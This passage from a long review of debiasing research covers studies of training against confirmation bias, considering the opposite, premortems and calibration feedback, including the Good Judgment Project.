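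Sellier and colleagues found such people at a French business school. The school offered its students the game about the missing neighbour, and nearly all of them volunteered. Between 6 and 49 days after the first gaming sessions, the students worked on a business case in one of their regular classes. The case was not on the syllabus, a different member of staff taught it, and nobody connected it with the game. By then, some students had played the game and others had signed up for a later session. After excluding students who might have known the case, the researchers had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

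The case puts the student in charge of a motor-racing team that must decide whether to race. The story and the prize money favour racing, but the engine may fail. One graph shows the temperature at each past engine failure, with no clear pattern apparent. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the races without failures. The student has to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail on a day this cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

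Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The article as first printed gives this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract on the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%. The lower figure is the right one:

(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 = 18.6%

In absolute terms, the difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 24. Korteling and colleagues read the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer, and called it too low to be substantial. A better reading is that one more student made the right choice for every seven or eight who played the game. This would be a good result for a single session of 80 to 100 minutes, although most of the trained students still chose to race.

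The students chose their own sessions, so the better decision-makers may have signed up first. Trained students did score somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game itself may have caused that. The difference in decisions remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for reflective thinking, grades and other characteristics. It also remained when they compared only the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case. These students should have been more alike, yet 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race. Both checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

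A harder problem is that withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, so a student who had merely become more hesitant would have scored as less biased. In the terms used for reviewers, a single case like this cannot separate greater sensitivity from a change of threshold. The researchers would have needed a second case in which the evidence favoured racing. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and adjusting for confidence left most of the effect in place, but this does not rule out greater caution about engines, which is different from low confidence in a decision.

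The students' written reasons are inconclusive. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The right answer depends on noticing the effect of temperature, yet trained students paid no more attention to temperature in their reasons than untrained students did. Sellier and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups had read the case equally closely. It also suggests that the trained students had not noticed the effect of temperature more often.

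Korteling and colleagues also object that the students may have learned only one trick, which is to look for evidence against a hypothesis. Confirmation bias includes much more than that, such as how people remember evidence and how they read an ambiguous report. This would explain why confirmation bias can seem resistant to training in one set of trials and trainable in another. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the training. If people learn a trick in a detective game and use it weeks later, without a reminder, on a problem about racing cars, they have learned something useful.

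### Training people who already have expertise

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, studied people closer than business students to those the intelligence agencies had in mind. They trained analysts who assess dangers such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism for a European government, at a conference attended by more than half of the country's analysts. The analysts heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the racing case as a group, so the case was now part of the training rather than the test. Master's students in risk-related programmes had the same training.

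The 56 analysts and 116 students both showed less confirmation bias after the training, on questions about national risks and on general ones. The training helped the two groups about equally, although the analysts had been less biased to begin with. But even in the best of the four conditions for each group, about 35% of the analysts' answers and 45% of the students' answers were still biased.

This is weaker evidence than the business-school study because the second test came straight after the lesson and there was no untrained group. Practice could explain the improvement. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions cannot, because half of each group started with one set and half with the other.

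Nearly half of the analysts and a tenth of the students said they already knew about cognitive biases, but this knowledge did not detectably predict how biased they were before the lesson. The bias blind spot shrank slightly after the training, but the people whose blind spot shrank most were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell most. If admitting to bias were a step toward correcting it, the same people should have improved most on both.

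The evidence on doctors is also mixed, and it is less direct. According to Morewedge and colleagues, graduate training in medicine appears to make people use statistics and logic more when reasoning about everyday problems. But doctors who compare two treatments are as easily swayed as patients by whether they read survival rates or death rates. Neither result comes from a course on diagnostic biases, and learning to reason about probabilities may not teach a doctor to notice when she has settled on a diagnosis too soon.

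### A semester of simple rules

The longest-lasting effects come from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 students in other philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking classes taught five rules, each forbidding a particular kind of inference. For example, one rule is not to treat money that can't be recovered as a reason to continue a project, and another is not to infer causation from correlation alone.

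In the first of two stages, the instructor taught with easy cases, in which most students already followed the rule. In one, a person eats a chocolate bar, gets a pimple the next day and concludes that chocolate causes acne. Almost everyone sees the flaw, and students often stated the rule themselves before the instructor asked them to commit to it. They also learned a rhyme for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", meaning that more ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones.

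For the rest of the semester, the students worked on harder cases. Someone who sees the flaw in the chocolate argument may miss the same flaw in an argument about capital punishment, a subject she has strong opinions about, or about an exercise programme that seemed to work for her. The instructor mixed the rules, so students had to work out which one applied. When they missed the right rule, the instructor reminded them of the easy case and let them resolve the inconsistency themselves.

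To test the students, the researchers presented arguments that broke the rules and asked how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Lower ratings were therefore better. Sixteen months after the course, 94 of the 397 students answered a new set of questions. These are their average ratings for the four rules on which the course made a difference:

| Flaw in the argument | Trained: before | Trained: 16 months after | Untrained: before | Untrained: 16 months after |
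|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.54 | 3.39 | 4.32 | 4.98 |
| Ignores the return to the average | 4.75 | 3.18 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Counts money already lost | 4.79 | 1.86 | 5.59 | 4.17 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 5.50 | 2.32 | 5.29 | 4.95 |

The fifth rule was about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Students rated those arguments at about 2 even before the course, so they had little left to learn.

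Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments that broke none of the rules, to see whether the course had simply made students reject everything, which could not be tested in the racing case. After 16 months, the trained students rated these arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the untrained students did, but rated the flawed arguments 1.1 to 2.6 points lower. They had become a little more sceptical in general, but most of the improvement was in telling bad arguments from good ones.

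These figures have several limitations. Students chose their own classes, and people who sign up for critical thinking may be more ready to learn it. Only 28 of the trained students answered the last survey, and those who had enjoyed or remembered the course may have been more likely to reply. The test had one question per rule, in the same format as before, and one of the researchers had taught the course, so former students had a strong cue to use the rules. By Korteling and colleagues' standard, this is near transfer. The size and duration of the effect are still remarkable, and an earlier study by the same team, with 395 students, had found a similar pattern up to 19 weeks after the course.

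### Which parts of the training matter

Most of these researchers credit practice and feedback. The evidence broadly supports them, since lectures usually do worse than training in which people make decisions and see the results. But few studies have varied only the feedback, and their results are less encouraging. Korteling and colleagues describe several experiments with different versions of a game called *MACBETH*. Bessarabova and colleagues found that players' blind spots shrank as much without explicit feedback about bias as with it. Dunbar and colleagues found no difference between immediate and delayed feedback for confirmation bias or the fundamental attribution error. An earlier experiment had suggested that explicit feedback helps against confirmation bias when people play twice, but that result can't be separated from differences between the test sites.

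These results suggest that telling someone "you showed confirmation bias here" adds less than one might expect. They do not show that people learn as well without any feedback, because players who were not told about their biases still made decisions and saw what happened in the game, which may have taught them something.

Repetition has somewhat better support. In three of the four studies that Korteling and colleagues counted, people who played a game twice reduced their biases more than people who played it once. But the benefit depended on the bias, and in one study it appeared only after 12 weeks, so a test straight after the second session would have missed it.

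Teaching people better rules for reasoning can also help, at least with biases that come from using a poor rule or none. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, social science students improved more in statistical reasoning between their first and last years at university than students of the humanities or natural sciences. Their courses had presumably taught them to think about samples and variation in human affairs, and much of that teaching need not have mentioned biases.

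A rule is only useful to someone who notices that it applies, and varied examples can help people notice. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes an experiment with 154 Hungarian students, 100 of whom attended a three-hour training session. Some learned definitions of biases and strategies against them, while others learned to recognise the same bias in situations that looked different. According to Korteling and colleagues, only the second method still showed an improvement four weeks later, and only on a combined score for four statistical biases, such as ignoring the size of a sample. Of the students taught by that method, 58% said the training on those biases had since led them to decide something differently, compared with 32% of those who had learned definitions. People's reports about their own improvement are not very reliable, but this difference is in the same direction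 as the test results.

Even short training can have some effect. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an online exercise in which people answer three questions that people usually get wrong, see the correct answers with explanations, and write a summary of what they have learned. The exercise improved their scores on a test of reflective thinking. But it ends with an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task, so people took the test after receiving the kind of cue that Kahneman said the world does not provide.

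The successful programmes combine so many ingredients that it is hard to tell which ones are necessary. Bishop and colleagues admit that their students may have improved because of grades, the rhymes or the embarrassment of contradicting themselves in class. They think the students already accepted the rules and needed practice in recognising where to use them. That would fit the finding that philosophers who knew about framing effects still showed them. It would also explain why the videos improved people's knowledge of biases much more than their judgments.

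## Asking people to consider the opposite

Someone who looks for reasons against her own answer can lower her confidence without knowing how biased she is. Suppose she has to choose between two answers and starts out undecided. One fact she knows favours the first answer by three to one, and another favours the second by two to one. If she recalls only the first fact, she should be 75% confident in the first answer. If she recalls both, the odds are 3 to 2, and she should be 60% confident. Telling her to look for reasons against her answer might bring the second fact to mind, whereas telling her to be unbiased doesn't.

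People rarely make this search unprompted. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that people tend to test the cases most likely to fit what they already believe, and that this general habit explains much of what psychologists call confirmation bias. If so, someone can want to be fair and still miss the evidence on the other side.

### "Be fair" against "consider the opposite"

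Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared the two kinds of instruction in *Considering the opposite*. In their first experiment, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people had rated the studies that agreed with them as better, and both sides had become more convinced of their views.

*How to overcome bias*, by Stafford, quotes the instructions given to two groups. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The other group was told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study as highly, or as poorly, "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side". Their instructions did not mention fairness. The group told to be objective was as biased as the people in the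 earlier experiment. The group that considered the opposite did not favour studies that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme.

The second experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. In a well-known task of this kind, by Mark Snyder and William Swann, people chose 12 questions from a list of 26 to ask a stranger. Some had to find out whether she was an extravert, and others whether she was an introvert. People tend to choose questions about the trait they are testing for, but almost anyone will sound outgoing when asked how they would liven up a party. As in the first experiment, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did. Across the two experiments, which had 150 participants, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite both through direct instructions and materials that made the opposite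 possibility more obvious.

A wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain the result because, as Lord and colleagues point out, the instruction to be fair put more of this pressure on participants and worked less well. The experiments don't show whether people would think of the opposite by themselves a week later, because the researchers told them what to compare just when they needed to make the comparison.

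### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, used the method to try to reduce overconfidence. Participants answered questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was.

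In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table shows overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
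| One reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Since this extra work didn't help, the other groups probably didn't improve just by working harder. The full list of reasons helped most. A single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, but it reduced overconfidence by about two points, which was not significant by itself.

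Puzzlingly, writing one reason of each kind had no clear effect. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. They asked another 44 people for a reason on each side before choosing an answer, but that didn't help either. Even people who had to write only a contrary reason found it hard. The researchers excluded 11 of these 66 people from the main analysis for writing only or mostly reasons in favour of their answers.

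People can also produce a contrary reason without giving it any weight. In the first experiment, confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the rated strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, and zero with the strength of the reasons against it. If people had weighed the reasons against, they would have been less sure of the answers with the strongest objections. Instead, the exercise seems to have made them a little less sure of everything, while they still used the supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust most.

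That is enough to improve calibration, but it does not help much with discrimination. Discrimination, measured by how far accuracy differed between levels of confidence, rose from 0.009 to 0.018, which was not significant. The Brier score did improve significantly, from 0.246 to 0.209. The participants had started out barely better than someone who says 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

The questions were also fairly hard, and people got about 63% right when answering in the ordinary way. Moore and Healy's work suggests that the same drop in confidence might do harm on easier questions.

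Results with professionals are weaker. In Goodman-Delahunty (2010), *Insightful or Wishful*, lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. Those who first gave reasons why they might not were no better calibrated. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden how far a witness's conviction for weapons offences damaged his credibility in an assault trial. Some first had to give reasons why it would and would not.

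Seven of the 143 professional judges who gave no reasons thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who gave reasons. The lay judges answered much the same whether or not they gave reasons. Zenker and colleagues call this weak evidence of a small effect among the professionals. It was not a very favourable test, because most judges gave the conviction no weight to begin with and asking for both sides had also done little for the students in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment.

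### Reasons against an anchor

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) starts from the theory that an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that fit it. Someone who considers whether the average German car costs 40,000 marks thinks of facts that fit that figure, such as the price of a Mercedes, and these are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate. If the theory is right, thinking of facts that point away from the anchor should reduce its effect.

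They tested this on 60 mechanics and car dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether the car was worth repairing. He said he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, or in other cases 5,000, and asked the expert for an estimate. Before half of the experts gave theirs, he told them that a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high) and asked what argued against it.

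| Figure the expert heard | Average estimate without the extra question | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

The experts had the car in front of them when they made their estimates. The question reduced the gap between the two groups from 1,043 marks to 347, a much better result than the warnings about anchors achieved.

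The mechanics may have only been polite, and the friend's opinion may have given them permission to disagree with a customer. To check, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students about German politics, for example the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next election, and gave them anchors described as random. Some students listed three arguments that he would win, some listed three that he would not, and some listed none. The arguments moved their estimates even though there was no customer to offend.

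The arguments moved estimates in whichever direction they pointed, and the anchors still had their own effect. Arguing for a low figure can offset a high anchor, but arguing for a high figure after a high anchor makes the bias worse. Mussweiler and colleagues say that people can use the method without knowing the direction or size of the bias. They are right about the size, but in the car experiment the experimenter told the expert which way the figure was wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that considering the opposite may distort a judgment that was not already distorted.

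### When a long list backfires

The page on hindsight bias that Fischhoff gave his volunteers suggested thinking of reasons for the wrong answer, but it had no effect. In 1977, the year he published that result, he and Paul Slovic had people *write* a short explanation of how an event that did not happen could have happened. According to Koriat and colleagues, this greatly reduced the bias, so making people carry out the step evidently did more than suggesting it.

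Asking people for many opposing possibilities can work worse than asking for a few. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most students also read who had won, and many of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the outcome they had read about or, if they did not know the outcome, to one particular side winning.

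| Group | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 45% | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | not tested | 58% |
| Knew it, listed two ways | 55% | 54% |
| Knew it, had to list ten ways | 76% | 68% |

The students asked to list ten ways found it hard, and on average they managed about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the other side never had much of a chance. Schwarz had found something similar in 1991. People who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive then rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

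Weak ideas at the end of a long list might also have made the whole case look weak. A follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, favours the first explanation, because the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their lack of knowledge about the subject.

A short list of two alternatives lowered the estimate from 58% to 54%, but the difference was not significant. The study is therefore evidence against using long lists, but it doesn't show that short ones work.

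Its first author's later career is a further reason for caution. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Sanna resigned after another psychologist found odd statistical patterns in his work, and Stanford University's *Lawrence Sanna* lists news of an eighth retraction. This does not show that anything is wrong with the 2002 experiments, but the backfire result needs support from researchers who did not work with him.

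The backfire is compatible with Koriat's first experiment, where asking for every reason worked best. Those participants had no quota and gave about three reasons per question.

### Opposites in the search for a rule

*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes a way to make the contrary case easier to find. In this task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a secret rule. They propose other sets of three, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it. The rule is that the numbers go up. Most people first think of something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and test it with sets like 8-10-12. These sets also fit the real rule, so testing them never reveals the mistake.

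The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60. One group learned to list the properties of the numbers, write down the opposite of each property and use the opposites to build new sets. For example, the opposite of "ascending" gives 6-4-2, which does not fit the rule and so shows that the order matters. Another group listed the properties but not their opposites, and the third had no training. Within three attempts, 78% of the people who used opposites found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without training.

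Close attention to the numbers did not help the second group, which shows that the opposites made the difference. People who used opposites also tested fewer sets before each guess than the untrained group, though they took longer to reach the answer. In earlier experiments, Michael Gorman and colleagues told people to test cases they expected to be wrong, which helped in a card game but not in the original number task. Telling people to prove themselves wrong may be too vague without a way to find cases that could do so.

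The task favours the method. Wason designed it so that people's first guess would be too narrow, but as Branchini and colleagues acknowledge, testing cases that should fit is often a good strategy elsewhere. "Ascending" also has an obvious opposite, while it is less clear what the opposite of a medical diagnosis would be.

### Premortems

A premortem applies the method to a plan. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed, and everyone writes down why. In *Performing a project premortem*, Klein (2007) explains that the team members then take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops that military planners used in the field.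 The software would have taken hours to run when they needed quick results. People may find such problems easier to raise when the leader has asked everyone for a reason the project failed.

In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Collins writes in *The premortem* that imagining the plan had failed lowered students' confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, alone or alongside its advantages. The students who imagined failure also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. Neither change shows that they judged the plan more accurately, because nobody knew how well it would have worked.

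*Improving Planning* comes closer to measuring results. Teams drawn from 52 US Army cadets completed six field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after the usual military method of checking a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people used either a premortem or a worst-case exercise to check a plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many problems and solutions people found. Looking for a failure at all may therefore matter more than imagining that failure is certain.

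### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often choose among several explanations, so there is no single opposite to consider. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the analysis of competing hypotheses for this situation. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

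Trials of the method have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, but only in people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported in 2019 that analysts skipped some steps and that the method might make their judgments less consistent.

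Filling in the table makes an analyst look at evidence she might have ignored, but the way the method adds up that evidence may be part of the trouble. Suppose a report is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under another. By Bayes's rule, it triples the odds of the first against the second. But if the report is consistent with both, an analyst who only counts inconsistencies gives it no weight.

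### When the method is worth the time

Koriat and colleagues allowed about three minutes per question for listing reasons. At that rate, a reviewer with 100 medical summaries to check would spend five hours just listing contrary reasons. The method makes more sense for a few judgments where a mistake would be serious and there is still time to change course, as there was with the algorithm and the laptops.

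The reviewer also has to know enough to find a real objection. A mechanic who hears that a car's price is too high can think of rust and mileage, but someone who knows nothing about cars can only make up a reason. It is probably better to ask for the one or two best reasons than to set a quota. It is probably also better to ask only for reasons against the answer, since people already have reasons for it. The objection can also come from another source, as when an interface shows reviewers a counter-argument or a model is prompted to look for bugs.

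The most useful objections are ones the reviewer can check, for example that a summary might give the adult dose when the patient is a child. If she writes only that the summary "might be wrong", she may feel slightly less sure and approve it anyway.

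## Practice with feedback and scoring

Someone who looks for reasons against her answers will probably become less confident, but she can't tell whether she was too confident before. A wrong answer that she is 90% sure of feels the same as a right one. If she writes down how sure she is and later checks her answers, she can see the direction and size of her error, which she can't learn by introspection. Wilson and Brekke thought people needed to know both to correct a bias.

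### A calibration exercise

In the usual exercise, a person answers two-choice questions like those in Koriat's experiments and states the probability that she is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After a couple of hundred questions, she finds out which answers were right and sees them grouped by how confident she was. Her table might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
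|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 30 | 25 | 83% |

Her average confidence was 74%, but only 65.5% of her answers were right, so she is overconfident by 8.5 points. Her confidence is about right when she is guessing, but at 80% and above she overstates her chances by 15 to 17 points. The next time she feels 80% sure, she should say 65%.

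To see how much this would help, one can split the Brier score into three parts, as Stone and Opel (2000) do in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at each level. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall, so it measures discrimination. Variability is p(1 − p), where p is the share right overall. For this table,

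0.230 = 0.014 − 0.010 + 0.226

If she always gave the recommended figure from the table, her calibration error would fall to zero and her score would improve to 0.216. Her resolution would stay the same, because she would still sort her answers into the same six groups.

She also needs a lot of answers. With 40 answers at 80% confidence, the share she gets right has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so that row alone barely shows that she is overconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a research programme for the US Navy, warns that small samples can give people unreliable feedback.

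### What people learn from their scores

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. As Stone and Opel describe it, after every session each person saw a graph of her calibration and her scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. People improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern.

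The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

Some months later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), compared 15 of the people they had trained with 12 untrained people and 8 researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence. The researchers included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered 500 general-knowledge questions. To measure whether people adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of a question, the study used the ratio

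sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard ones) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

which would be 1 for someone who adjusted perfectly.

| Group | Right answers | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Trained, 3 to 12 months earlier | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.006 | 0.30 |
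| Researchers | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.010 | 0.60 |

All eight researchers were underconfident. They had apparently learned from the literature that people are overconfident and then corrected too far, as one would expect of people who know the direction of a bias but not its size in their own case. This is evidence that knowing about a bias can change judgments, but the change left the researchers about as badly calibrated as people who had never heard of overconfidence.

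The trained group had the lowest calibration error and had become more careful about claiming certainty. Its members gave 100% confidence to about 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people gave it to 22% and were right on 85%. But trained people were no better than untrained people at telling hard questions from easy ones. The test was also about as difficult as the training questions, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede may have improved the trained group's scores. Its members may have learned a level of confidence that suited questions of that difficulty.

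Experiments on other kinds of feedback suggest the same thing. Stone and Opel taught people to make judgments about art history. Some received feedback on their performance, such as how overconfident they had been, which reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Others received information about the art, which improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident. In an earlier study by Benson and Önkal, people forecasting football games didn't get better at discrimination even when the feedback was about their discrimination. That makes sense, because learning that you are bad at telling winners from losers doesn't teach you how to tell them apart.

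A test with professionals showed the risk of training that mainly lowers confidence. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The course includes six practice tests with feedback and a method for putting a number on confidence. The analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she would rather spin the wheel, her figure is too high. She then assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her figure.

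Before and after the course, the analysts judged statements about city populations as true or false and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow at first and improved greatly. They were *under*confident about the true-or-false statements to begin with, and the course made them more so. Testing only the ranges would have made the course look like a clear success. The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their sense of when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but it is hard to see why merely taking a second test would make people more underconfident.

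### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who have learned to state probabilities well. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. The summary of a 1981 review for the US Navy, reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), called forecasters "quite well calibrated" and most other people poorly calibrated.

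Weather forecasters' work resembles the calibration exercise. A forecaster gives a probability of rain for tomorrow, finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. But nobody assigned people at random to become forecasters, and forecasters have better data than most people who make predictions. The 1981 review could not establish whether their success with temperature ranges came from training, experience, special instructions or the nature of temperature itself.

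*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* reports that a sample of the service's rain forecasts was relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination. The weak discrimination may partly reflect how hard rain is to predict. A forecaster can learn from her record that it rains on 30% of the days when she says 30%, but she needs better meteorology to tell which of those days will be rainy.

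### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which also paid for the debiasing games, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, estimated the probability of 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. They could update their forecasts until a question closed.

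Some volunteers took a 45-minute lesson in probability at the start of the year. It taught them to start with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. For example, to estimate whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly within four months, a forecaster could start from how often that had happened in earlier four-month periods. The lesson also taught them to average estimates from models, polls and experts, to extend past trends with care, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. Short questions tested their understanding.

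In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to this lesson, to a lesson in imagining different scenarios, or to no lesson. They separately randomised whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. Because they crossed the two assignments, they could compare trained and untrained people who worked in the same way. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. These are the averages for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

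| Forecasters | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, first year | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In teams, first year | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Alone, second year | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams, second year | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The lesson helped people in both settings, and working in a team helped more, although team members had also received some instruction in working together. But in the first week of the second year's questions, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

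The project continued for two more years with revised lessons, none longer than an hour. Among people who worked alone, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. The gain was modest but remarkable for so short a lesson, and it lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. But forecasters could reread the material, and the project repeated the training each year, so the results do not show how long the effect of a single lesson would last. The four-year comparison also left out people who had answered only a few questions, which could have distorted it if the training affected who kept going.

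Everyone in the tournament could see their own Brier scores, whether or not they had taken the lesson, so the experiment tested the lesson and not the feedback. People who had already taken part for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they chose to do so, and may have been more motivated or had more recent news. The benefits of training and teamwork remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when and how often people made forecasts.

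The lesson improved both calibration and resolution, with stronger statistical evidence for resolution. Feedback on performance had not improved discrimination in the laboratory. The lesson probably did better because it showed people where to look for evidence. In the fourth year, trained forecasters noted which principles they had used, and the forecasts based on a reference class were among the most accurate. However, the forecasters may have used reference classes mainly on questions that suited the method.

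The project's best-known result is about its "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters from the first year. The project put them into elite teams, and their average score in the middle weeks of the second year's questions was 0.19, far ahead of everyone else. But they had been chosen for their accuracy, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so we cannot tell how much of their lead came from talent, effort or good colleagues.

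A smaller study found an effect in the same direction as the randomised results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast American college football for 11 weeks. Less than half an hour on the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

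### When experience teaches

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied people who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus that expertise in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

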